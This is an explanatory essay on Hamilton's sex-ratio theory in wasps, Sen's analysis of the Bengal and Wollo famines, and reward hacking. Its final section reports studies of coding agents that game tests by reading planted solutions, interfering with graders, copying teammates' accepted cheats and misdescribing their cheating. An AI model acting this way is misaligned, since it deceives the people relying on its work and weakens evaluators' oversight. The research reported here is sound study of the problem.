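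Hamilton predicted that when *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in the same patch, the share of sons will be (*n* − 1)/2*n*. He called this share "unbeatable", meaning that once it is established, a different inherited ratio cannot spread.

For two mothers, the formula gives one son in every four offspring, or three females for each male. A mother's success can be counted as the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If she replaces one daughter with a son, he can expect three matings, but half of them would otherwise have gone to his brothers, so she gains one and a half. She also loses one and a half: one for the daughter, and a half because there was an even chance that one of her sons would have mated with that daughter. She therefore gains nothing by changing.

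With ten mothers, only a tenth of the new son's matings would otherwise have gone to his brothers. Sons are then worth almost as much as in Fisher's argument, and the predicted share of sons rises to 45%. It approaches half as the number of mothers grows, because each male competes increasingly with unrelated males.

| Mothers in the patch | Sons by Hamilton's formula | Sons after the correction for wasps |
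|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (in practice, just enough) | 0% (in practice, just enough) |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

The correction is necessary because wasps inherit their genes in an unusual way. A fertilised egg becomes a female and an unfertilised egg becomes a male, so a son has no father. Frequent mating between brothers and sisters makes a mother more closely related to her daughters, but no more closely related to her sons. This moves the best ratio further towards daughters.

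Hamilton's computer simulation of wasps with two mothers per patch put the unbeatable share of males between 20.5% and 21.5%, and he could not explain why it was below the 25% given by his formula. In *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, Taylor and Bulmer (1980) derived that formula more rigorously and found that the version for wasps is (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/[*n*(4*n* − 1)], which gives 3/14, or 21.4%, for two mothers.

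### Werren's experiments with parasitic wasps

The jewel wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, lays its eggs on the pupae of flies. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes mating habits that are close to those in Hamilton's model. The males have short wings and cannot fly, so they stay near the pupa and compete for emerging females. The females typically mate once, then fly off to find new hosts.

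Hamilton already had some evidence from this species. In 1966, H. G. Wylie had reported that females produced 20% sons under control conditions, but 59% when other wasps were walking over a host that already contained eggs. Hamilton claimed only that the direction of this change agreed with his theory. His formula doesn't allow a figure as high as 59% for any number of mothers.

The American biologist John Werren extended the theory and tested it in papers published in 1980 and 1983. He considered how many sons and daughters a female should produce when another female has already laid eggs on the host. Suppose the earlier brood consists of 45 daughters and 5 sons, and the latecomer has only 5 eggs to lay. If all 5 become sons, they will get about half the matings with the 45 females, which will pass on more of her genes than 5 daughters would. The latecomer should therefore lay only sons.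 If she has 50 eggs, the same calculation gives 11 sons and 39 daughters, because too many sons would compete with one another.

Werren found that latecomers did produce a larger share of sons when their broods were small relative to the earlier one. This is partly because of the order in which the females lay their eggs. Greeff and Kjellberg report that a latecomer lays at least seven sons before any daughters, whereas the earlier female lays at least three daughters before any sons. A latecomer with few eggs therefore produces only sons, even if she cannot count the eggs already there.

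In the University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios*, an exercise based on Werren's 1983 work, students put 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 or 12 females with four fly pupae and compare the sex ratios of the offspring. Based on Hamilton's reasoning, they expect a higher proportion of sons when more females share the pupae.

### Counting dead mothers in figs

Fig wasps allowed researchers to test the theory in nature. A female enters a fig through a narrow opening, lays her eggs in the flowers inside and, in many species, dies there. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. Researchers can therefore open a fig just before the new generation emerges, count the dead mothers, and compare the ratio of sons to daughters with the prediction for that number of mothers.

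Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, reported that sex ratios in 13 species agreed qualitatively with the theory for figs with one or two mothers. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* (2009) gives typical figures of about 10% sons with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four, levelling off near half as the number of mothers increases.

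Those round numbers make the fit look better than it is. Greeff and Kjellberg compiled 36 data sets on 25 species and found that the share of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers, but by less than predicted. On average it was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. Single mothers produced about 12% sons, which is more than their daughters seem to need for mating, but male fig wasps also have to chew an exit hole for the females. In one species, a lone male managed this 63% of the time and four males together 89%.

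Herre and others have argued that sex ratios differ most from the theory's predictions in conditions that a species rarely meets. If nearly every fig has one mother, genes that produce the wrong ratio in figs with three mothers seldom reduce their carriers' reproductive success, so selection has little opportunity to remove them. Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations show how much the strength of selection varies. In a population that produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who produces only 10% sons has 80% more reproductive success than the others would in her place. But for a mother who shares a fig with one other and lays 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, and anything from 42 to 48 lowers her reproductive success by no more than about 0.1%.

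Some of the adjustment is automatic, because females lay most of their sons early and the share of sons therefore rises when each female lays fewer eggs, as happens in a crowded fig. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed females of five species with ether after one hour of laying. Between 66% and 70% of these females' offspring were male, compared with 14–21% for females that laid for their whole lives.

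In at least two species this cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers put several females in a fig but allowed only one to produce offspring, by cutting off the others' egg-laying organs or sterilising their eggs with radiation. That one female produced more sons than she would have alone.

### Whether such explanations can fit anything

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues were too quick to explain every trait as an adaptation. They said that when one adaptive story failed, biologists thought of another, and that they accepted stories because they were plausible. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take other causes seriously, including that a trait might be a by-product of something else. Wang and colleagues explain the fig wasps' sex ratios as such a by-product, although selection may also have shaped the order in which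 wasps lay sons and daughters.

Hamilton's formula is less open than most adaptive explanations to the complaint that it was fitted to known results. Its only variable is the number of mothers, which researchers can count, so nobody can adjust it to match the observed sex ratio. He published it 13 years before Werren's first test and 20 years before Herre's study of 13 species. The mites and bark beetles in his own paper are weaker evidence, since he knew about them when he wrote it.

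Some of the theory's predictions did not match the data. Hamilton's own fig wasp data, published in 1979, contained fewer sons than he had predicted, and he concluded that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified". In *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004) tested a prediction that female jewel wasps would lay a larger share of daughters after mating with a brother than after mating with an unrelated male, and found that they did not.

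Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies more strongly to the explanations that biologists have added since. In *Sclerodermus* wasps, large groups of mothers still produce very few sons, contrary to Hamilton's formula. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* (Iritani, West and Abe, 2021) showed mathematically that cooperation between related females could increase the bias towards daughters. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) proposed instead that some mothers suppress the others' production of sons. Either explanation could be right, but both came after the observation they explain. Greeff and Kjellberg discuss eleven explanations for the surplus of daughters in fig wasps and judge only four unlikely.

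Biologists may have exaggerated how closely fig wasps fit the theory, partly because most studies compare averages. An average can match the prediction even if no individual mother does. Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, therefore used genetic tests to match offspring to their mothers. A model in which each female responds to both her own and the other female's number of eggs explained the data 36 times better than one in which she responds only to her own. Even so, large broods contained fewer sons than the model's optimum. Hamilton's theory has predicted the direction and rough size of changes in sex ratios well, but not the exact percentages.

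### What the forecaster had to know

Fisher and Hamilton both started from the selection criterion, the number of copies of a gene that reach later generations. Counting grandchildren is usually an adequate substitute, but not always. A Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so a version that makes its carriers father only sons will spread, even if this harms the species. Hamilton calculated that if one male in a thousand carried such a chromosome and each female had two young, the expected number of females would fall below one by the fifteenth generation. Anyone who assumed that selection preserves species would have ruled this out.

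Selection also requires heritable differences in the sex ratio. Wasps are convenient here because a mother can produce a son by not fertilising an egg, so small changes in her behaviour can alter the ratio.

The mating structure determines which sex ratio does best. In one bark beetle species whose broods mate before dispersing, 21 of 196 beetles were male. In a related species whose males probably mate with females in their new galleries, 26 of 58 were male. A biologist could tell these cases apart by where the beetles mate, but not by how many females a male can fertilise.

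For two mothers on one host, Hamilton's formula gives a quarter sons, and he scored the pair's combined success as 3. He also compared this answer with what people might guess from their general view of nature. Someone who believed that animals act for the good of the group would expect almost no sons, because this gives the pair the highest combined score, 4. Someone who saw nature as a war of all against all would expect half sons, for a score of 2. Hamilton found it "pleasing" that his answer lay exactly midway between the two guesses.

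## Food markets during famines

In *Poverty and Famines*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1981) argues that merchants have little reason to bring grain to a district where starving people have nothing to sell. Someone who would send spare grain to the hungriest people may expect merchants to do the same. During a famine in Orissa, in eastern India, in 1865–66, a British commissioner named Ravenshaw complained that private traders had brought in very little, although by the ordinary rules of political economy the urgent demand for grain "ought to have created a supply". Sen replies that those rules concern demand from people who can pay.

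### Bengal in 1943

A famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, killed about 1.5 million people by the official count and about three million by Sen's. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone in October 1942 and a fungus disease had damaged the main winter crop, and Japan had conquered Burma, which had exported rice to Bengal.

Sen added up harvests and imports and found that the supply of rice in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. When he included wheat and allowed for population growth, he found about 9% more food per person than in 1941, when Bengal had no famine. Yet the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August.

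Wages rose much less. Sen used the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district to work out how much rice an unskilled labourer could buy with a day's pay.

| | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
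| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

Barbers, fishermen and craftsmen were in a similar position, since hungry customers gave up haircuts and fish before they gave up rice. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941. Peasants could eat the rice they grew, and share-croppers received part of the crop as pay. In five villages that one researcher surveyed in Faridpur district, 52% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18% of families of peasants and share-croppers.

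Sen attributes the price rise largely to the war. The government printed money to pay for military construction, and people who worked on it or in war industries could spend more on food. Employers and public bodies in Calcutta guaranteed food to more than a million employees. From March 1943 the government bought rice in the countryside for the city at market prices, and rural prices then rose very sharply. Farmers and traders also held back more of the winter harvest than usual. Labourers without war work or guaranteed food had to compete for rice with those who had them.

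### The objection from arithmetic

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick published a refutation of Sen in 1986. He argues that if Bengal had its usual amount of food and millions of people starved, others must have eaten the victims' share. If the million employees with guaranteed supplies had eaten it, each would have had to eat six times as much rice as normal. If all six million inhabitants of Greater Calcutta had shared it, each would have had to eat twice as much as normal and buy most of it at famine prices. Bowbrick calculates from records of grain arriving in the city that consumption there fell by between 12% and 45%.

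Both of his multiples equal 8% to 10% of the food of Bengal's 60 million people. Sen therefore has to explain where about a tenth of the food went. Farmers and traders may have stored some of it, but they sold most of their stocks during the year and prices kept rising.

More likely, the food never existed. Sen's totals depend on crop forecasts, which *Amartya Sen, the Bengal Famine and the Nobel Prize* describes as among the worst statistics ever produced. It also reports that several economists have used these data to conclude that supply was probably 11% lower in 1943 than in 1941. Nobody recorded how much old rice remained from earlier harvests, so Sen had to infer it from the supply in previous years. 1941 was also a poor year for comparison, because Bengal had shortages and local outbreaks of famine then too, which the government contained with relief.

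Bowbrick's arithmetic makes a real shortage probable, but a shortage of a tenth doesn't explain why labourers' families became destitute about three times as often as those of peasants and share-croppers in the same villages. Bowbrick objects that Sen's main figures on destitution by occupation come from unweighted survey data, but the Faridpur figures, which come from a separate survey, show the same pattern.

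In *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, Osmani (1993) defends Sen on this narrower ground. He says that shortages can cause famines, but that the total supply of food cannot show who will starve. That depends on each group's "entitlement", Sen's term for everything its members can legally obtain by growing it, trading for it or claiming it from the state. Bowbrick himself thinks it obvious that the people who die in a famine are those who cannot afford food.

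Osmani's defence makes Sen's theory harder to refute but less informative, because no famine could count against the theory if a famine is by definition a failure of entitlements. The theory is still useful as advice about what to measure. In November 1942, months before deaths from starvation peaked, a labourer's daily wage in Birbhum already bought less than two-fifths of the rice it had bought a year earlier.

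### Wollo in 1973

The Ethiopian famine of 1972–74 killed between 50,000 and 200,000 people. It was worst in 1973, and the hardest-hit province was Wollo, in the north-east, where the rains had failed. Sen estimates from a government survey of harvests that Ethiopia as a whole produced at most about 7% less food than normal. Wollo was clearly short of food, so the question is why more did not arrive from the rest of the country.

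Sen argues that people in Wollo could not pay for food. When a farmer's crop failed, the family lost both its food and the income it might have used to buy more. Farmers then dismissed their servants and sent away dependants, and weavers and water carriers lost their customers. Afar herders normally sold animals to buy grain, but they lost many of their animals to the drought. Companies growing cotton and sugar had already taken over some of the herders' best dry-season pasture.

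Herders further south, in the Ogaden region, suffered a similar collapse in 1974. Sen calculates that the amount of grain herders could get for an average herd fell by about 85%, more because animal prices fell relative to grain than because animals died. Families all had to sell livestock at once, and few people wanted to buy it.

Grain prices in Wollo hardly changed in 1973. In Dessie, the province's main grain market, milling wheat and white sorghum cost the same as their average over the previous three years, and maize cost 2% less. Prices were typically only a little higher than in the capital, Addis Ababa, so merchants had little to gain by taking grain north. Some grain even left Wollo for Addis Ababa and Asmera, though Sen thinks the amount was probably small.

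Stephen Devereux (1988), in *Entitlements, Availability and Famine*, argued that Sen had underestimated the failure of supply. Much of Wollo had poor roads and badly connected markets, so food might not have reached many villages even if people there had been able to pay. Sen had rejected this explanation because the country's main north–south highway ran through the worst-affected area, and starving people stopped cars and buses on it to ask for food. He also reasoned that if they had been able to pay and only transport had been lacking, prices should have soared.

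This answer is good for places near the highway but weaker for remote villages, because Sen's prices are yearly averages from the province's main market. Such averages can hide a brief rise, and Sen acknowledges reports of one. *Ethiopian Famines 1973-1985*, a later case study, concludes that a fall in food availability was largely to blame, but still uses Sen's approach to explain why particular occupational groups became destitute. Most plausibly, the drought created the shortage, and poverty and bad roads both kept merchants from relieving it.

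An official who relied on grain prices to predict famine would have foreseen the one in Bengal but missed the one in Wollo. Prices rise when people compete to buy food, and the hungriest people in Wollo had stopped competing for it.

### Preferences weighted by income

Unlike natural selection, a market responds to human wants, in proportion to what each buyer can spend. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how it combines different people's wants, at least in an idealised case.

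In this idealised case, the market reaches a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which the amount of each good that people want to buy equals the amount that others want to sell. According to the first welfare theorem, the result is efficient: nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem requires several conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
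- People can trade everything they care about, including future deliveries of grain and insurance against a failed harvest.
- What one person consumes or produces affects others only through prices.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

Bengal and Wollo were far from meeting these conditions. Few labourers could insure themselves against a fivefold rise in the price of rice. But even a market that met every condition could let people starve, because an efficient result need not be fair or humane. Leaving a destitute family hungry counts as efficient if feeding them means taking grain from a rich family that would rather keep it.

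Takashi Negishi (1960) showed in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that such a market, in competitive equilibrium, maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. A person's utility is a number that rises with their consumption, but by less and less as they consume more. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the utility they would gain from a little more money. Rich people gain little utility from extra money, so their weights are large.

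Suppose two people spend all their income on grain at a price of 1 per sack, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of the number of sacks they buy. The rich person has an income of 100 and buys 100 sacks, while the poor person has an income of 1 and buys one. The marginal utility of income is then 1 divided by income, so it is 1/100 for the rich person and 1 for the poor person. Their weights are therefore 100 and 1.

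If the rich person gets *x* sacks and the poor person *y*, the market maximises 100 ln *x* + ln *y*, where *x* and *y* add up to 101. The sum is largest when moving a little grain from one person to the other no longer changes it, which happens when 100/*x* = 1/*y*. That gives the rich person 100 sacks and the poor person one, which is what they bought. A planner who weighted both people equally would have given them 50.5 sacks each.

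These weights follow from what people own and can sell, without anyone choosing them, and they also depend on how one measures utility. If the marginal utility of income fell with the square of income, the same two people would have weights of 10,000 and 1. With logarithmic utility, a labourer whose wage buys only 24% as much rice as before, as in Birbhum in May 1943, has only 24% of the original weight, even though an extra handful of rice has become about four times as valuable to that labourer.

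When incomes are similar, someone who values everyone's welfare equally can therefore forecast a market fairly well by assuming it will produce what they would prefer. The forecast gets worse as incomes diverge, and a famine makes them diverge quickly.

### When profit brings food in

Hunger and high prices often occur in the same place, which gives merchants a reason to bring food there. In *Railroads and the Demise of Famine in Colonial India* (2017), Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson studied the spread of railways across India between 1861 and 1930. Railways reached districts at different times, so the researchers could compare how much a lack of rain harmed people in districts with and without railways.

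Once a district had a railway, its food prices rose less when the rains failed, because grain could come from elsewhere. Farmers' money incomes became more sensitive to rainfall, since a poor harvest no longer sold at such a high price. But what those incomes could buy varied less than before, and so did the death rate. Railways could also have carried grain out of hungry districts, as trucks later did in Wollo, but on balance trade protected people from local droughts.

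Bengal might have benefited from more trade in 1943. Winter rice cost about 14 rupees a maund there, but 8 in neighbouring Bihar and about 6 in Orissa. Merchants could have profited by taking rice to Bengal, but each province had banned exports. The government of India ordered free trade across the region in May, then ended it in July after prices in the neighbouring provinces had climbed to their legal limits. More imports would have gone first to people who could pay, though they might also have lowered the price for everyone else.

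Merchants who store grain can help too, even if they do it only to get a better price. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that if dealers keep prices too low after a bad harvest, people eat too much early on and the food runs out before the next harvest. Bowbrick thinks that traders in Bengal saved many lives by holding back rice, because the government had no effective rationing. He adds that the resulting high prices meant the poor died rather than the rich, and brought traders and large farmers enormous profits. Sen, who doubts that there was much of a shortage, counts speculation among the causes of the famine. If there was enough rice for everyone, holding it back only made it less affordable.

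People seem to find it hard to believe that greedy sellers can do any good. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies of how people judge profit-seeking. American participants tended to see the profits of real companies and industries as conflicting with their value to society. They also expected a hypothetical organisation to do more harm if the researchers called it "for-profit" instead of "non-profit". These beliefs weakened when the researchers prompted participants to think about a firm's long-term incentives, such as the need to keep its customers.

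The participants inferred a bad result from a selfish motive. They were not forecasting famines, but a forecaster could easily make the same error about grain merchants. Ravenshaw made a similar error in inferring a good result from an urgent need. Both inferences leave out what merchants would have to do to make money.

According to Bowbrick, officials in Bengal lost time because they believed that speculators and hoarders were hiding plenty of rice. Early in 1943 they tried to frighten them into selling by releasing 23,000 tons of government rice, less than the province normally ate in a day, but prices did not fall. A propaganda campaign in April and May had no visible effect either. In June officials searched from house to house for secret stocks and found too little rice to last until the November harvest.

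## Programs that earn the score without doing the task

Programmers who evolve or train software choose how to score it so that they get a particular result, and often they do. Sometimes, though, the software earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

### Simulated creatures and digital organisms

In digital evolution, a computer makes slightly altered copies of small programs, and those that do best leave the most copies. In many experiments, "best" means the highest score on a formula the researcher wrote. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose experiments surprised them.

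In the early 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to evolve ways of moving over land. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over, some with a somersault, which moved them fast enough to score well. Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its speed, so that falling no longer counted.

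Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then measured how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures now evolved into a long pole with heavy blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. Either measure would work for comparing human athletes, whose body shapes are fixed, but evolution could change the creatures' shapes and produce bodies that Krcah had not considered.

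Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, self-copying programs of the kind that Goldsby and colleagues used. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They did not need to understand that they were being tested, because the deletions removed mutants that copied faster in the test and left those that copied faster only elsewhere.

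Ofria then varied the test inputs to match normal conditions. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that raised their speed only part of the time, so some still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking each family line and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

These stories can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected, but this is an impression rather than a count. Some of the surprises were welcome, because evolution produced better solutions than the researchers had thought possible.

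### Coding agents and the tests that score them

Researchers have measured how often coding agents earn the score without doing the task. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes automatic tests. Passing is a proxy for working code, but an agent can also pass by finding the answers, interfering with the scoring or writing code that handles only the tested cases.

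METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and roughly 30% on another. On one task in the second set, it cheated in every run. o3 could see the whole scoring function in that set, which made cheating easier and may have suggested it. But METR says those tasks may also have been harder, and it used different software to connect the model to them, so visible scoring may explain only part of the difference.

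Unlike Sims's creatures, which had no information about what he wanted, o3 had plenty of information about what its users wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also varied the instructions on one task, running each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduces the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, 95% when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when METR said the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease. A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so the wording had no clear effect. On this task, o3 usually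 planned to cheat even though it knew what people wanted, so a forecaster would have been wrong to expect that knowledge to prevent cheating.

The forecaster would also have gone wrong by imagining a human programmer in the same position. METR paid people to do its tasks, with higher pay for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

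METR's tests gave o3 no reward. The cheating was presumably a habit from training, where similar behaviour had paid.

### Training, difficulty and loopholes

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-like jobs such as cleaning data and searching through logs. The models could do every job honestly, but they could also take shortcuts, such as copying results from a file meant for the grader. Two of Anthropic's Claude models cheated in 0% of runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9%, the highest. The rate for o3 was 11.8%.

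DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same design and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went directly to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in only 0.6% of runs. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, but points out that all of the training after pretraining differed between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

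*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of cheating rose in all four, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In one test outside programming, a customer-service chatbot was supposed to invite every customer to rate it, but it could protect its average rating by leaving out the link for angry customers. The rate rose by 43% on average in tests like this and by 301% in the coding tests, which most resemble the models' training. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat.

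A simple example shows how reinforcement learning could have this effect. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts at a hard task, 10 solve it honestly and 20 pass by cheating. Although 98% of the attempts were honest, two thirds of the rewards go to cheating, so training makes cheating more likely. If the task is easier and 600 attempts solve it honestly, 20 cheating attempts earn only about 3% of the rewards. Developers who read a random sample of attempts might see almost no cheating in either case.

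Rogero describes a more directly relevant experiment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 on the assumption that its grader would reward something other than what the people it worked for wanted. They found that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

Difficulty also matters once training is over. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, in which an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12, and left the loopholes unchanged. All 13 models exploited the loopholes more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance, but it is very unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

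Thaman then closed the loopholes by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the scoring and checking the intermediate steps. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman chose the original set-up to match common practice in testing agents, so other tests probably have similar gaps. For *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models found a way for 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure does not measure how often agents use such gaps unasked.

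### Warnings and planted answers

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the reference solution and the scoring tests in a folder that agents could open, and automatically recorded whether they did. They ran five agents on 89 tasks, first with no warning and then with increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent used the planted files.

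| | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | There may be a leak; don't exploit it | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably overstates the problem. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which few people would call cheating. The second column is more informative. They consider it the most realistic, because designers can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom know in advance which loophole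 to name.

Instructions affected four of these agents much more than they had affected o3 a year earlier. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that telling three other models to build original solutions sharply reduced cheating and barely affected their ability to solve problems. This doesn't hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model's cheating rate also varies from test to test. Roth and colleagues ran the four agents other than Gemini on two more benchmarks. The agents cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on one, where honest code cannot pass, and in at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

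The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where agents have to break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI takes this as a sign that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model and not just on its ability. Rogero's overview also finds mixed evidence on how capability relates to cheating. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

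### Cheating that spreads among agents

Many companies now run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Vaid used programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

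When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The sentence described the selection criterion without giving permission to cheat, and for many agents it outweighed the explicit rule.

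When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of them cheated too. In a later experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals permission and also supplies a method. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the same method more often when it was marked as accepted, but some still copied it when it was marked as rejected.

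Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the first round after it started, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% cheated after three rounds. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

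Nobody retrained the model during these experiments. Each team was a small optimising process, in which agents produced code, an automatic test marked some of it as accepted, and other agents copied what they saw. Cheating can therefore become common in a group of agents even if the model they run on rarely cheats by itself.

The percentages apply to an unusual situation, because an agent that followed the rules could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. They also varied with the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. That may not carry over to other settings, since Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

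### Using the rates in a forecast

In most of the tests where an agent could succeed honestly, most runs were honest. Someone who predicted honest work every time would have been right in over 99% of o3's runs on METR's first set of tasks, and in at least 86% of runs for each of Thaman's models on the standard tasks. Rogero cites similar evidence from ordinary use. Transluce, a research group, examined records of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or evaded oversight. It found many cases of each, but classed just under 2% of the sessions as severe.

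The forecast is much less reliable for runs with high scores. Cheating is most common on hard tasks, where few honest attempts succeed, so cheating runs can make up a large share of the successes. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

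A forecaster who knows only that the designers want working code must make the same prediction for both of Thaman's set-ups. A forecaster who also knows how the scoring works and which files the agent can read would expect less cheating in the second. None of these researchers asked people to make forecasts, so this advantage is an inference from how the rates changed. The inference is fairly safe, because cheating fell by almost 90% when Thaman changed the set-up and kept the models the same.

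Knowing the gaps in the tests isn't enough to predict whether a particular model will exploit them. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same rules with the same faulty tests, but one cheated nearly every time it saw an accepted cheat and the other never cheated.

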